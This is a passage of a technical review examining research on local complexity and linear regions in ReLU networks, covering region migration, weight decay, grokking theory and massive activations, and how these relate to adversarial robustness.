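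The effect of batch size is harder to interpret. Humayun and colleagues suggest that larger batches make region migration happen earlier because they make the training steps less noisy. But a step with 512 images also processes eight times as many images as a step with 64. If robustness arrived in a quarter as many steps with the larger batch, the network would still have processed twice as many images. Comparing batch sizes at equal numbers of images would help to separate the two explanations.

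The paper is inconsistent about weight decay. According to the summary table, it delays late robustness on MNIST. According to the main text, it can delay or hasten region migration for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, depending on the amount. According to the appendix, increasing weight decay delays or removes the second descent around training images, and strong weight decay also shortens the ascent and lowers its peak.

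All three statements refer to the same plots, which are captioned as showing a fully connected network on MNIST. The counts suggest that the caption is wrong. At a radius of 0.1, they range from about 125 to 250 around training images, but in the MNIST experiment that varies the amount of data, they stay near 10 or below at the same radius. If the plots do come from the convolutional network, nothing shown supports the MNIST entry for weight decay. Either way, the direction of the effect is unsettled, and the plots cover seven weight decay values from 0 to 1 but don't measure robustness.

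### A second descent with random labels

The random-label experiment best tests whether a second descent implies generalisation. Humayun and colleagues gave MNIST images random labels and trained fully connected networks on between 1,000 and 60,000 of them for up to a million steps. The labels are unrelated to the images, so a network can fit them only by memorising and should get about 10% of new digits right, the same as guessing.

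The networks still went through an ascent and then region migration. With more random labels to memorise, the ascent lasted longer and the second descent came later. A second descent can therefore occur without any generalisation, and using it to forecast test accuracy in these runs would have wrongly predicted generalisation.

When the labels are random, the second descent may still accompany a kind of robustness. As boundaries move away from the training images, the network's answers there could become harder to change, even though they are arbitrary. One could test this directly by attacking the training images throughout the run and recording how many the network still classifies with their assigned random labels. If that share rose during the second descent, the descent would indicate stable predictions, whether or not the network had learned anything that applies to new images.

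The timing might be more informative than the shape. When the training set grew from 1,000 to 60,000 images, the second descent came earlier with true labels and later with random ones. A late peak could therefore be a sign of heavy memorisation, but a forecaster would need to know when the peak normally comes for that network, dataset and batch size to recognise it as late.

### Batch normalisation and ImageNet

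Without a learned shift, batch normalisation positions each boundary by subtracting the batch mean, the constant that minimises the boundary's average squared distance from the batch in the layer's input space. Keeping boundaries close to the batch works against region migration.

When Humayun and colleagues added batch normalisation to the convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the count was higher and the first descent disappeared. Accuracy under attack no longer rose late in training. They give conflicting accounts of the second descent. In the main text they write that the count rose for a while and then fell, with less migration than before, but in the appendix they write that batch normalisation removes the second descent.

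If the main text is right, local complexity fell late in this network's training without late robustness. That would contradict their claim that the rise and subsequent fall "always results in delayed generalization or robustness". They could reply that the fall was too small, since local complexity stayed higher than in the network without batch normalisation, or that robustness would have come with more training, which their summary table leaves open. The first reply would mean that how low local complexity gets matters more than whether it is falling, and they don't say how low it must get before robustness should appear.

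Batch normalisation also changes the size of the gradients and the way the weights grow, so these runs can't show that blocking region migration is what prevented robustness. Showing that would take an intervention that moves the boundaries and changes little else.

They also trained ResNet18 with batch normalisation on the full ImageNet dataset, which has more than a million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The count around 1,000 test images kept rising, with no sign of region migration. ResNet18's top prediction is normally correct for about 70% of unseen ImageNet photographs, compared with 0.1% by chance. If this run came close to that accuracy, the network generalised without a second descent.

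Humayun and colleagues write that the count rises "indefinitely", which is too strong for a run of finite length. They also say that the count generally rises until interpolation, and ResNet18 is too small to fit ImageNet almost perfectly in ordinary training. The run may therefore have ended before a second descent would be expected.

The convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 show more clearly that ordinary generalisation didn't depend on a second descent. Their test accuracy peaked during the ascent, before the second descent began, and held during that descent.

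### Reinforcement learning

The runs so far all used a fixed training set, but in reinforcement learning the data change as the network learns. The network, called the policy, chooses actions that affect which situations it meets, and training adjusts it to earn more reward. In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) counted exactly how many region boundaries a policy crosses along its path from one situation to the next. They divided this count by the length of the path and the number of neurons to get a density.

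They trained ReLU networks of 18 sizes, with 32 to 192 neurons, on four simulated movement tasks, repeating each run with five random seeds. Their main training method was PPO, a standard algorithm that limits how far the policy changes in each update. They measured the density along fixed paths, which came from the finished policy and were also used to measure earlier versions of the network. They also measured it along current paths, which came from the policy at that point in training.

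On HalfCheetah, a simulated running figure, the density rose gradually by about 50% along the fixed paths but fell along the current paths. The policy crossed more boundaries as it improved, but the distance it travelled grew by a larger factor. For example, if a policy with 100 neurons crosses 100 boundaries over a distance of 10 and later crosses 200 over a distance of 40, its density falls from 0.1 to 0.05.

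The same network can therefore produce a rising or falling curve, depending on where the experimenter counts boundaries. A falling curve along changing paths doesn't show that boundaries left any particular place. Counting around fixed training images avoids this problem, so the second descent in the image networks is better evidence that boundaries moved.

Cohan and colleagues chose networks that could earn close to the best known rewards. These networks learned good policies while the density along the final paths rose, with no late fall. With SAC, an algorithm that also rewards varied behaviour, the density started high, dropped quickly and then rose. This resembles the first descent and the ascent, but no second descent followed. The researchers suggest that SAC's reward for variety and its different starting weights caused the early drop.

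They then trained networks to copy the actions of finished policies, a form of ordinary supervised learning, and the general rise disappeared. They suggest this may be because the copying network receives data from all stages of the task from the start, or because its starting weights have a different effect. Reinforcement learning also has no fixed set of examples to interpolate, so the explanation from the image networks doesn't predict when a second descent should occur. These results limit how widely the three-part curve applies but don't contradict the cases where it has been found.

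### Learning without labels

Self-supervised learning trains a network on unlabelled images. A typical method makes two altered copies of an image, for example by cropping and blurring it, and trains the network to give both copies similar outputs. Contrastive methods also push the outputs for different images apart. Self-distillation methods don't do this, so they use other techniques to stop the network from giving every image the same output, a failure called representation collapse.

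Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, compared these methods with supervised training on MNIST and FashionMNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. They used SplineCam to count regions in a flat slice through three images from different classes, over 100 passes through the data. Four of the seven methods show the range of results:

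| Method | Type | MNIST regions | MNIST accuracy | FashionMNIST regions | FashionMNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | supervised | 12,817 | 88.0% | 78,178 | 80.1% |
| SimCLR | contrastive | 4,297 | 83.5% | 8,080 | 75.7% |
| MoCo | contrastive | 8,731 | 66.4% | 35,996 | 70.9% |
| SimSiam | self-distillation | 3,653 | 79.2% | 10,731 | 75.2% |

Muthivhi and van Zyl emphasise that self-supervised networks need far fewer regions for comparable accuracy. SimCLR supports this, as it had a third of the classifier's regions on MNIST and its accuracy was 4.5 points lower. But across all seven methods, the rank correlation between region count and accuracy is about 0.6 on both datasets, so methods with more regions tended to be more accurate. The main exception is MoCo, which had many regions but the lowest accuracy on both datasets. Seven methods are too few for a firm conclusion,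 and 88% is a low accuracy for MNIST, so these networks may not represent well-trained ones.

The curves over time also varied with the method. The region counts of SimCLR and MoCo grew steadily after the early part of training. The two self-distillation methods, SimSiam and BYOL, came closest to a three-part curve, with an early fall, a slight rise, and then a slow merging of regions. Muthivhi and van Zyl describe the curves for the supervised methods inconsistently. In the text, they describe a rapid rise in the first ten passes and a slight fall from about the twentieth, but in the caption they describe a slight fall followed by a rapid rise. They did not measure accuracy under attack, so these curves cannot show whether late merging brings robustness.

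They also made a network fail on purpose by removing the part of SimSiam that helps to prevent collapse. By about step 150, the network had only 5% of its original regions. The spread of its outputs, which is usually monitored for signs of collapse, began to shrink gradually only at step 400. The drop in region count therefore came about 250 steps earlier, a clearer lead than in any of the robustness runs, but here it preceded failure. A network that gives every image the same output needs hardly any bends, and altering an image is almost never enough to change its answer. Because a fall in region count can accompany either useful robustness or a complete loss of information, performance must also be measured to distinguish them.

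## Bounds for ReLU networks: why local complexity might fall late

Humayun and colleagues find it unsurprising that a classifier's bends end up near the decision boundary, where its output has to change, but they write that it is unclear why the bends move there so late in training. Patel and Montufar offer part of a theory. They prove inequalities that link a version of local complexity to the rank of the network's features, the steepness of its output around the data, and the size of its weights. They then combine the link to weight size with an existing theory of grokking to suggest why local complexity falls late.

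### A density instead of a count

Their version of local complexity is a density. They keep the weights fixed, add a small random amount to every bias, and measure how much switching boundary falls, on average, inside a tiny ball around an input x:

f(x) = lim (ε → 0) E[vol(B ∩ Bε(x))] / vol(Bε(x))

B is the set of inputs where the slope of the network's function jumps, and Bε(x) is the ball of radius ε around x. The volume of B is a number of points when the input is one-dimensional and a length when it is two-dimensional. E is the average over the noise, which is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Local complexity (density), written LC in the formulas below, is the average of f(x) over the data.

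The noise acts much like the radius in the count. Individual boundaries are distinct when the noise is small and blur together as it grows. Patel and Montufar mapped the density for a two-input network trained to reproduce a greyscale picture of a rabbit. The map's general pattern stayed the same when they also added noise to the weights.

To derive the density for one neuron with one input, Patel and Montufar subtract the bias β, so the neuron computes ReLU(wx − β) and bends at x = β/w. Let b be β with noise added.

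1. The bend b/w lies within ε of x when b lies within |w|ε of wx.
2. This range of values for b has length 2|w|ε. For small ε, its probability is therefore about 2|w|ε · ρ(wx), where ρ is the Gaussian density with mean β and standard deviation σ.
3. Dividing by 2ε, the length of the interval around x, gives f(x) = |w| ρ(wx).

Now multiply both w and β by a constant c. The bend stays at β/w, but the density changes. With w = 1, β = 1 and σ = 0.1, the results are:

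| c | Position of the bend | Density at x = 1 | Density at x = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 7.98 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.99 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.99 | 1.21 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

A count with radius 0.1 would be one at x = 1 and zero at x = 1.2 in every row. The density differs between rows because the same noise in the bias shifts the bend further when the weight is small. Halving the parameters spreads the density out, so it falls at the bend and rises nearby. Once the parameters are small enough, it falls everywhere.

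The density can therefore drop late in training without any boundary moving, because the weights shrink. It can also differ between two networks that compute the same function, since dividing the neuron's output by c would cancel the change. Making the noise proportional to each neuron's weights would remove this effect in the one-neuron case, but the published definition uses the same σ throughout.

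### The formula for deep networks

For a deep ReLU network, the main theorem adds up the same expression over all neurons:

LC ≈ Σᵢ E[‖∇zᵢ(x)‖ · ρᵢ(zᵢ(x)) · 1ᵢ(x)]

Here zᵢ(x) is the sum entering neuron i before its bias is added, and ‖∇zᵢ(x)‖, which replaces |w|, measures how steeply that sum changes with the input. The function ρᵢ is the probability density of the neuron's noisy bias. The factor 1ᵢ(x) is 1 if a chain of active neurons connects neuron i to the output, and 0 otherwise. The average is over both the data and the noise.

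The proof adapts an argument by Hanin and Rolnick, who studied the average number of regions over random parameters. Patel and Montufar instead centre the noise on the network's current biases and average over the data, so they can follow one network through training. Averaging over the data can still hide large differences between inputs. Hanin and Rolnick measured the distance to the nearest boundary from 10,000 random inputs with the same mean and variance as MNIST images, and it varied over many orders of magnitude.

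Deeper neurons are more sensitive to the scale of the weights. In a chain of two neurons with weights w₁ and w₂, the sum entering the first has slope w₁, and the sum entering the second has slope w₁w₂ wherever the first is active. Doubling both weights doubles the first slope and quadruples the second.

Since a Gaussian density never exceeds 1/(√(2π)σ), the theorem gives a simple upper bound:

LC ≤ 1/(√(2π)σ) · Σᵢ E‖∇zᵢ(x)‖

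If all the neurons' sums vary gently around the data, the density must be low. The reverse is much harder to prove, because a steep neuron may be far from switching. For example, ReLU(10x) has slope 10 for data between 5 and 6, but it bends only at 0, so with small noise its density around the data is almost zero.

Patel and Montufar do prove a lower bound, in which the total steepness is multiplied by a factor a and two corrections are subtracted. The factor is

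a = exp(−η²/2σ²) / (√(2π)σ),

where η has to be large enough that most neurons' sums lie within η of their biases. If η is ten times σ, the exponential is about 10⁻²². The bound is therefore informative only when the noise is comparable to the usual distance between a neuron's sum and its threshold, and noise that large makes the density much less local. One of the corrections allows for neurons cut off from the output, and in the networks of reasonable width that they tested, there were none.

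### The rank of learned features

A layer's features are the sums that enter its neurons. Inside a linear region, these features change linearly with the input, and the rank is the number of independent directions in which they can move. If a layer computes x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ + 2x₂, its features can move only along a line, so the rank is 1. Local rank is the average rank over the data.

In practice, Patel and Montufar count only directions that the layer stretches by at least a factor ε. Writing rₗ for this approximate local rank in layer l and nₗ for the number of neurons there, they obtain a bound of the form

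LC ≤ K · Σₗ √(G²rₗ + ε²nₗ).

G limits how much any layer can stretch a small input change, and K depends on the noise and the size of the network. A low rank therefore puts an upper bound on the density. They also prove that a low density limits the number of strongly stretched directions, but this result relies on the weak lower bound above. Their proof of the upper bound treats the largest row of a matrix as the sum of all the rows. A standard inequality fixes this step but changes the constant.

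The density and the rank need not move together under these bounds, since the density can fall well below its upper bound while the rank stays the same. Shrinking weights may also explain part of any agreement between them, because smaller weights reduce the number of directions stretched by at least ε even if the exact rank doesn't change.

Local rank and density did move together in a synthetic task. Patel and Montufar trained a four-layer network, 200 neurons wide, to predict two numbers from 100 correlated ones, and repeated the run six times with different correlations. Both quantities dropped suddenly late in training, and the correlation between them was 0.85 in the second layer, 0.96 in the third and 0.99 in the fourth. On MNIST, local rank changed in a more complicated way, but its late drop roughly coincided with the second fall in density and the gain in robustness.

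### From steepness to robustness

A gentler function is harder to push across a decision boundary. Patel and Montufar define total variation, TV, as the average steepness of the network's output over the data, E‖∇N(x)‖. Their bound has the form

TV ≤ C/(La) · (LC + corrections),

where L is the number of layers, a is the factor from the lower bound, and C is the most that the rest of the network can magnify a change in any layer's output. A low density limits the average steepness, provided that C stays under control. A high density doesn't imply a steep function, because a network can have many slight bends.

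The density can also fall while the steepness rises. For example, a network with a single neuron and output weight v computes v · ReLU(wx − β). Where the neuron is on, the slope has size |vw|, but the density does not depend on v. If w halves and v triples, the function becomes 1.5 times as steep, while the maximum density halves. The bound still holds because C triples.

To relate total variation to adversarial robustness, Patel and Montufar consider a network with one input and one output that classifies x as positive when N(x) > 0. Suppose N(x̄) is greater than a margin γ, and the data have a density of at least c everywhere within ε of x̄. If TV ≤ cγ, the network also classifies every input within ε of x̄ as positive. For the classification to change, the output would have to fall by more than γ, which would add more than cγ to the total variation.

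For example, let the data have density 0.45 from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, and density 0.1 in the gap between. The network outputs 3 on the left and −3 on the right, and falls across the gap with slope −6. Its total variation is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. At x̄ = 0.5, with γ = 2.9 and ε = 0.4, this is below the limit of 0.45 × 2.9 ≈ 1.3, so the guarantee holds. If the same drop happened between 0 and 1, total variation would be 2.7, which is above the limit, and the guarantee would no longer apply. This is consistent with region migration, in which the function changes fastest away from the data.

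The condition is strict, however. If the data are spread evenly over a single interval, it holds only when the network's output is constant on that interval.

The argument also fails when the input has more than one dimension. In one dimension, a dip of depth d adds 2d to the summed steepness, however narrow it is. In two dimensions, a cone-shaped dip of depth d and radius r has slope d/r over an area of πr², so it adds only πdr. Narrowing the dip can make this contribution arbitrarily small while leaving an adversarial input at the bottom. Low average steepness therefore can't rule out adversarial inputs near an image with 784 pixels.

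Patel and Montufar also argue that small gradients make it harder for PGD to find adversarial inputs. But the usual form of PGD uses only the sign of each gradient, so its steps are the same size whether the gradient is large or small. Small gradients help the network because each step changes the output less, and how much this matters depends on the margin. For example, doubling a network's output doubles both its total variation and its margin without changing any of its predicted classes.

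### The MNIST replication

In their main MNIST experiment, Patel and Montufar trained a four-layer network, 200 neurons wide, on 1,000 images. Its starting weights were twice as large as in He initialisation, a standard method that sets their size according to the number of inputs to each neuron. They measured density and total variation on test images, and omitted the factor 1ᵢ(x) from the density, which can only make the density larger. Late in training, both measures dropped while accuracy on adversarial images rose.

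They then repeated the experiment with starting weights of the standard size and three times that size. In both cases, the density fell late and accuracy under attack rose. But total variation no longer tracked the density when the starting weights were smaller. In a network with standard starting weights, it spiked late in training while the density was falling. These results support the link between density and robustness more than they support the proposed explanation for it.

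The bound allows total variation to rise if C rises too, so the spike doesn't contradict it. To check whether C had risen, Patel and Montufar estimated it by multiplying the weight matrices of the later layers. Total variation divided by this estimate fell along with the density, as the bound would suggest. They repeated the run eight times and found the same behaviour.

They call the estimate crude, and it can be too low. For example, the function ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|, which has a slope of 1 or −1, but multiplying its weight matrices gives 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. The network's margins may also have grown at the same time, which could explain the spike. Plotting total variation divided by the margin would show whether the function had become steeper in a way that matters for robustness.

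### Smaller weights and a lower ceiling

The link to weight size matters most for the timing of the fall. The sum entering a neuron in layer l can't be steeper than the product of the sizes of the first l weight matrices, because a ReLU never magnifies a change. Small weights therefore force the density to be low, while large weights allow a high density but don't require one.

Patel and Montufar go further and state the bound in terms of representation cost, the smallest overall parameter size with which the network could compute the same function. This would make the bound a statement about the function itself, but the step fails even for one neuron. The density of v · ReLU(x − 1) doesn't depend on v, so it stays the same as v shrinks towards zero. The representation cost shrinks to zero, because the same function equals √v · ReLU(√v · x − √v), whose parameters are all small. A bound proportional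 to a power of the representation cost would therefore fall below the density. The argument has to use the size of the network's actual weights.

### Why the fall might come late

Weight size can explain the timing only if it starts to matter late in training. Lyu, Jin and colleagues prove in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) that this can happen when a network starts with large weights and trains with a small amount of weight decay.

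Training starts from a fixed set of parameters, chosen so that the network's initial output is zero, and multiplied by a large number α. The analysis assumes that multiplying all the parameters by c multiplies the output by c to the power L. With α = 100 and L = 2, the output is magnified 10,000 times, so a relative change in the parameters of about one part in 10,000 can be enough to fit the data. The network therefore fits the training data while its parameters still point in almost the same direction as at the start. In this early period, called the kernel regime, it behaves like a linear model built on features fixed at initialisation.

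Meanwhile, weight decay of strength λ shrinks the parameters to about αe^(−λt) times the fixed starting set. The magnification has worn off by about

t = (1/λ) log α.

Small changes of direction can then no longer fit the data, so the network has to reorganise its weights. It enters what Lyu and colleagues call the rich regime, in which training favours the smallest weights that classify every training example by a fixed margin. They prove that, for any small constant δ, the network is still in the kernel regime at (1 − δ) times this switching time. By (1 + δ) times the switching time, the direction of the parameters has at some point come close to one that meets the basic conditions for such a small-weight solution. The sharp transition is a limiting result, because the proof takes the size of the weights, α, to infinity, rather than the size of the network.

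One of their experiments provides a rough check of the timing. They trained a model to complete a 97-by-97 multiplication table from 5% of its entries, with α = 10, λ = 0.0001 and a step size of 0.1. The formula predicts the switch at about 230,000 steps. The model fitted the known entries in about ten steps, and its error on the remaining entries dropped sharply at about a million steps, roughly four times the predicted number.

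Patel and Montufar suggest that the density stays near its starting value in the kernel regime and falls in the rich regime. For the rich regime, they use a result by Lyu and colleagues on the size of the weights to derive an upper bound on the density. This bound is proportional to log(1/λ), where λ is the weight decay, so reducing λ from 0.001 to 0.000001 would double it. A more rigorous version of the bound applies only if training reaches the best possible small-weight solution, and Lyu and colleagues don't prove that it does.

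For the kernel regime, they prove that the density of a network with one hidden layer barely changes if its parameters barely move. But in the theory of Lyu and colleagues, weight decay shrinks the parameters enormously during this period, and only their direction stays nearly fixed. Shrinking alone can change the density, as the one-neuron table shows, so this proof doesn't establish that the density stays level until the switch.

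They call the whole account a heuristic because the theorem requires a network whose output varies smoothly with its parameters, and ReLU networks don't satisfy this everywhere. They think a more careful analysis could extend the theorem. The exceptions matter here because smoothness fails for a training image exactly when a switching boundary passes through it, and a theory of region migration would have to describe these crossings.

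As further evidence for a switch, they reduced the weights of a network with 5,000 hidden neurons to two dimensions and plotted them. The weights formed more intricate clusters at step 1,000,000 than at step 494, which was around the start of the drop. Two snapshots can show that the weights changed, but not when they changed or whether the change was abrupt.

### Runs that do not fit the account

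The main image and GPT runs of Humayun and colleagues used no weight decay (λ = 0). The predicted switching time and the upper bound on the density are then both infinite, so the account doesn't predict when the second descent begins in these runs.

A broader version of the theory might still apply. Training without weight decay can also favour larger margins, and Lyu and colleagues found that a network trained this way on modular addition eventually generalised perfectly, though without a sharp transition. But this version would need a new prediction for the timing, and it couldn't rely on shrinking weights. Fahradyan and colleagues propose a different mechanism, in which a few very large activations move inputs away from the boundaries.

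Strong weight decay delayed or removed the second descent in some of the 2024 runs, whereas the formula predicts that doubling λ halves the wait. This is less of a problem for the theorem, which covers only small amounts of weight decay. In experiments on modular addition, Lyu and colleagues found that increasing weight decay made generalisation come earlier up to a point, beyond which accuracy on the training data collapsed. The 2024 results rule out a general rule that more weight decay brings an earlier fall, but they don't refute the result for small λ.

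When Patel and Montufar increased weight decay in their own networks, the density tended to drop earlier and ended at a lower level, as predicted. A straight line based on their theoretical ceiling accounted for about 70% of the variation in the final density. But smaller weights can reduce the density without moving any boundaries, so this result can't show that more weight decay made region migration come earlier. Measuring the count at the same checkpoints would help settle this.

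Even a correctly predicted switch wouldn't guarantee better generalisation. Lyu and colleagues built a classification task in which the early solution had 100% test accuracy. After the switch, test accuracy fell to nearly 50%, which they call "misgrokking". The model was linear in its input throughout training, so it had no bends for training to remove. The same kind of model showed ordinary grokking on a task where only three of the 100,000 inputs mattered, because the late preference for small weights suited that task.

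Patel and Montufar expect networks with simpler arrangements of linear regions to generalise well, but they don't prove any bound on the gap between training and test performance, and they leave a proof to future work. Any such proof would have to account for the networks trained on random labels, whose region counts also fell late.

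## Very large activations: testing a cause of the second descent by intervention

Shrinking weights can't explain when the second descent happens in runs without weight decay. Fahradyan and colleagues argue that a few very large activations move each data point away from the switching boundaries, a cause that doesn't require weight decay. They tested this by altering trained networks.

An activation is a number that one layer of a network passes to the next. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) called the rare activations that are larger than 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median "massive activations". In the language model LLaMA2-7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 activations in a layer's output for a short sentence were massive. The largest was about 2,000, and the median was about 0.2. The massive activations barely changed with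 the text, so they worked like fixed biases.

Massive activations usually appear in an early layer and last through most of the network. They last because residual connections add a layer's input to its output, so a large value remains until a later layer cancels it.

### Distance from a boundary

If a neuron has weights w and bias b, the distance from its input x to its switching boundary is

d = |w · x + b| / ‖w‖,

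where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. Take a neuron with weights (3, 4) and bias −5. At x = (1, 1) its sum is 2 and its boundary is 2/5 = 0.4 away. If the first activation grows to 10, the sum becomes 29 and the distance 5.8. But a neuron with weights (0, 1) and bias −0.9 ignores the first activation, so its boundary stays 0.1 away from both points.

Fahradyan and colleagues' proposition rules out such neurons. It guarantees a distance of more than δ from every boundary in a layer if, for some η between 0 and 1, three conditions hold:

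1. The rest of the input vector is shorter than η times the large activation xₖ.
2. Every neuron's weight on xₖ is larger than η times the length of its other weights.
3. For every neuron, |xₖ| > (δ‖w‖ + |b|) / (|wₖ| − η‖w₋ₖ‖), where w₋ₖ stands for the other weights.

With η = 0.2, the first neuron meets the first two conditions at x = (10, 1), because 1 < 2 and 3 > 0.8. The third condition then guarantees any distance below 3.4. This is less than the true distance of 5.8 because the proof assumes that the other activations counteract the large one.

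The second condition is hard to meet. In a layer with 200 inputs and random weights, a neuron's weight on any one input is typically about a fourteenth of the length of the vector of its other weights. For the least sensitive of 200 neurons, this ratio is only about 1/2,000, so the large activation would have to be about 2,000 times as long as the rest of the activation vector. Training may change these proportions, and the count can fall when most boundaries, rather than all of them, are far away. The proposition therefore shows that the mechanism is possible, but not that trained networks meet its conditions.

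The effect also occurs when no single activation dominates. When Humayun and colleagues moved the neighbourhood in a random, untrained network from the origin to a point where all 784 coordinates were 10, the count fell. Fahradyan and colleagues say they don't know why networks develop a few huge activations instead of many moderately large ones.

The large activations in their fully connected network on MNIST also differed from fixed biases because they appeared in different positions for different classes. This helps to explain why boundaries gather between classes. For example, if one class sits at (10, 1) and another at (1, 10), a neuron with weights (1, −1) and no bias has its boundary on the diagonal between them, about 6.4 from each. A large activation shared by all classes would push both in the same direction and couldn't separate them this way.

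### Deeper layers and normalisation

Fahradyan and colleagues extend the result to a whole network with residual connections. In their theorem, each layer can stretch the neighbourhood by a factor of up to 1 + α, where α is the most that any layer's weights can magnify a change. With α = 1, the neighbourhood could be 2,048 times as wide by the twelfth layer, and the large activation would have to keep boundaries outside all of it. The theorem also requires the activation to be large from the start, so it applies only to the layers after the one that creates the large activation.

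It also leaves out attention and normalisation, which matters for transformers. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes how current language models rescale the vector entering each block to a fixed length. After rescaling, no activation can be larger than the square root of the vector's dimension, so a massive activation can't move the point arbitrarily far from the next boundaries.

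Normalisation can also lower the count by shrinking the neighbourhood. Suppose normalisation rescales two-dimensional vectors to length √2. Raising the second activation of (1, 1) by 0.1 moves the rescaled vector by about 0.07. The same change to (1000, 1) moves it by about 0.00014, so the neighbourhood is less likely to reach a boundary. This would explain a lower count in transformers, but it isn't the mechanism in the theorem.

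### Six networks followed through training

Fahradyan and colleagues followed six networks. Two vision transformers and a ResNet were trained on photographs. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and usually adds a "class token", a vector from which it predicts the label. They also used public training checkpoints of Pythia 160M, a language model with 160 million parameters.

| Network and data | Attack limit (ε) | Where the large activations appeared |
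|---|---|---|
| Fully connected with residual connections, MNIST | 0.03 | from the first layer |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 0.0025 | growing gradually with depth |
| ViT Tiny, CIFAR-10 | 0.0025 | from early layers |
| ViT Small, Imagenette | 0.0025 | from early layers, on the class token |
| GPT, Shakespeare | 0.01 | from early layers, on every character |
| Pythia 160M, The Pile | 0.001 | from early layers, on every token |

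In all six, they report that large activations, region migration and robustness emerged together. They describe the late fall in local complexity but don't say whether a first descent and an ascent came before it. These runs are therefore stronger evidence for the link between the late fall and robustness than for the three-part curve.

These experiments also tested robustness to much smaller changes than the original ones did. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.0025 is less than one brightness level, and a twelfth of 0.03, the smallest limit that Humayun and colleagues used in any experiment. For the GPT and Pythia, the attack changed the vectors that represent the text. It also left out the only part of AutoAttack that doesn't use gradients, which is the best protection against mistaking a failed attack for robustness.

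The delay was less evident in the larger Pythia 1.4B, because region migration happened relatively early in training. Fahradyan and colleagues suggest that the model's much larger dataset made migration happen earlier, as more training images did on MNIST.

They also use "massive activation" more broadly than its original definition. Sun, Chen and colleagues reserved the term for large values on very few tokens and distinguished them from "outlier features", which are large across many tokens. By that definition, the GPT's large activations, which occur on every character, look more like outlier features. Findings on the Qwen 2.5 family of language models differ in the same way. Fahradyan and colleagues found large activations on all tokens, whereas Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that almost any token has massive activations when it comes first, but rarely when it comes later. Findings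 about one kind of large activation may not apply to the other.

### When the large activations grow

*Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025) independently followed nine Pythia models, including the 160M model, over 143,000 training steps. It measured the ratio of the largest activation in each layer to the median. Massive activations were absent at the start. In the middle layers the ratio generally kept rising until training ended, while in the first few and last few layers it peaked early and then declined.

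They interpret the early peak as a sign of two stages of training. But they also fitted both shapes with a single smooth formula that has five adjustable parameters and accounted for 98.4% of the variation on average. Such a curve can peak without a change in the underlying dynamics.

The differences between layers suggest a test of the proposed cause. If large activations keep boundaries away from the data, boundaries should move back towards it in layers where those activations shrink. The test would need separate counts for each layer, because the published counts add up all layers and a continued fall in some could hide a rise in others. It would also need the activations' actual sizes, because the ratio can fall just because the median grows.

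### Setting the largest activations to zero

Fahradyan and colleagues zeroed the largest activations in three trained networks and compared the effect with zeroing the same number of randomly chosen activations. Because this lowered ordinary accuracy, they measured consistency, which is the share of predictions that stay the same under attack, whether or not they are correct.

| Network | Activations set to zero | Accuracy | Consistency | Local complexity |
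|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny | none | 71.88% | 39.84% | 47.55 |
| | largest 4 | 59.38% | 21.88% | 61.97 |
| | random 4 | 71.72% | 38.75% | 47.20 |
| GPT | none | 63.48% | 59.38% | 11.65 |
| | largest 4 | 25.98% | 1.95% | 43.09 |
| | random 4 | 63.67% | 57.30% | 11.62 |
| Pythia 160M | none | 41.21% | 6.64% | 2,483.28 |
| | largest 6 | 21.09% | 0.98% | 3,255.83 |
| | random 6 | 40.55% | 6.05% | 2,517.70 |

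Zeroing the largest activations raised local complexity in every network and nearly quadrupled it in the GPT. In the fully connected network on MNIST, removing the dominant activation from the last layer's input increased the number of regions in a slice through that input space from 3,083 to 4,558. Reducing the activation to 66%, 33% and 0% of its original value brought boundaries progressively closer to the data.

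This is good evidence that the large activations help to keep the count low in these finished networks. The evidence that they protect predictions is weaker, because general damage to the networks may have made their predictions easier to change. Local complexity rose by about 30% in both ViT Tiny and Pythia, but consistency fell by 45% in ViT Tiny and by 85% in Pythia. Accuracy fell by 17% and 49% respectively, so the loss of consistency followed the general damage more closely than the rise in the count. Three networks are too few to settle the matter. Even before the intervention, an attack changed more than 93% of Pythia's predictions.

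Predictions can also be stable across many linear regions. *Characterizing Stable Regions in the Residual Stream of LLMs* describes parts of a transformer's internal space where small changes barely affect the output. These stable regions emerge during training and appear to be much larger than linear regions, so a linear region's boundary near a data point needn't make the prediction there unstable.

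The random control doesn't separate these explanations. Most activations are tiny compared with the massive ones, so zeroing four at random hardly changes the vector. Sun, Chen and colleagues used a more informative control in LLaMA2-7B, where they fixed four massive activations at their usual average instead of zeroing them. Zeroing them cut average accuracy on five sets of questions from 68.95% to 36.75%, but fixing them left it at 68.94%. The same control in the GPT would show whether a constant value is enough to keep local complexity low and predictions stable. Researchers could also reduce accuracy by the same amount in some other way and check whether the count rises as much.

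### The start of the fall

Removing an activation after training can show whether it keeps local complexity low, but not whether it started the drop. The zeroing experiment could give the same result if weight changes first moved the boundaries away and large activations later helped to keep them away. If large activations cause the drop, they must grow before or during it, and preventing their growth must weaken or remove it. Fahradyan and colleagues report that the two changes occurred together, but they didn't prevent large activations from forming.

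That experiment is feasible. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained language models with seven billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Adding normalisation after each block reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, while perplexity, a measure of prediction error, improved slightly from 10.1 to 9.8. Replacing normalisation with a bounded function applied to each activation separately reduced the largest activation to 153, with a perplexity of 10.0. Neither change worsened perplexity, so comparing the local complexity of these models would avoid the collapse in accuracy that complicates the zeroing results.

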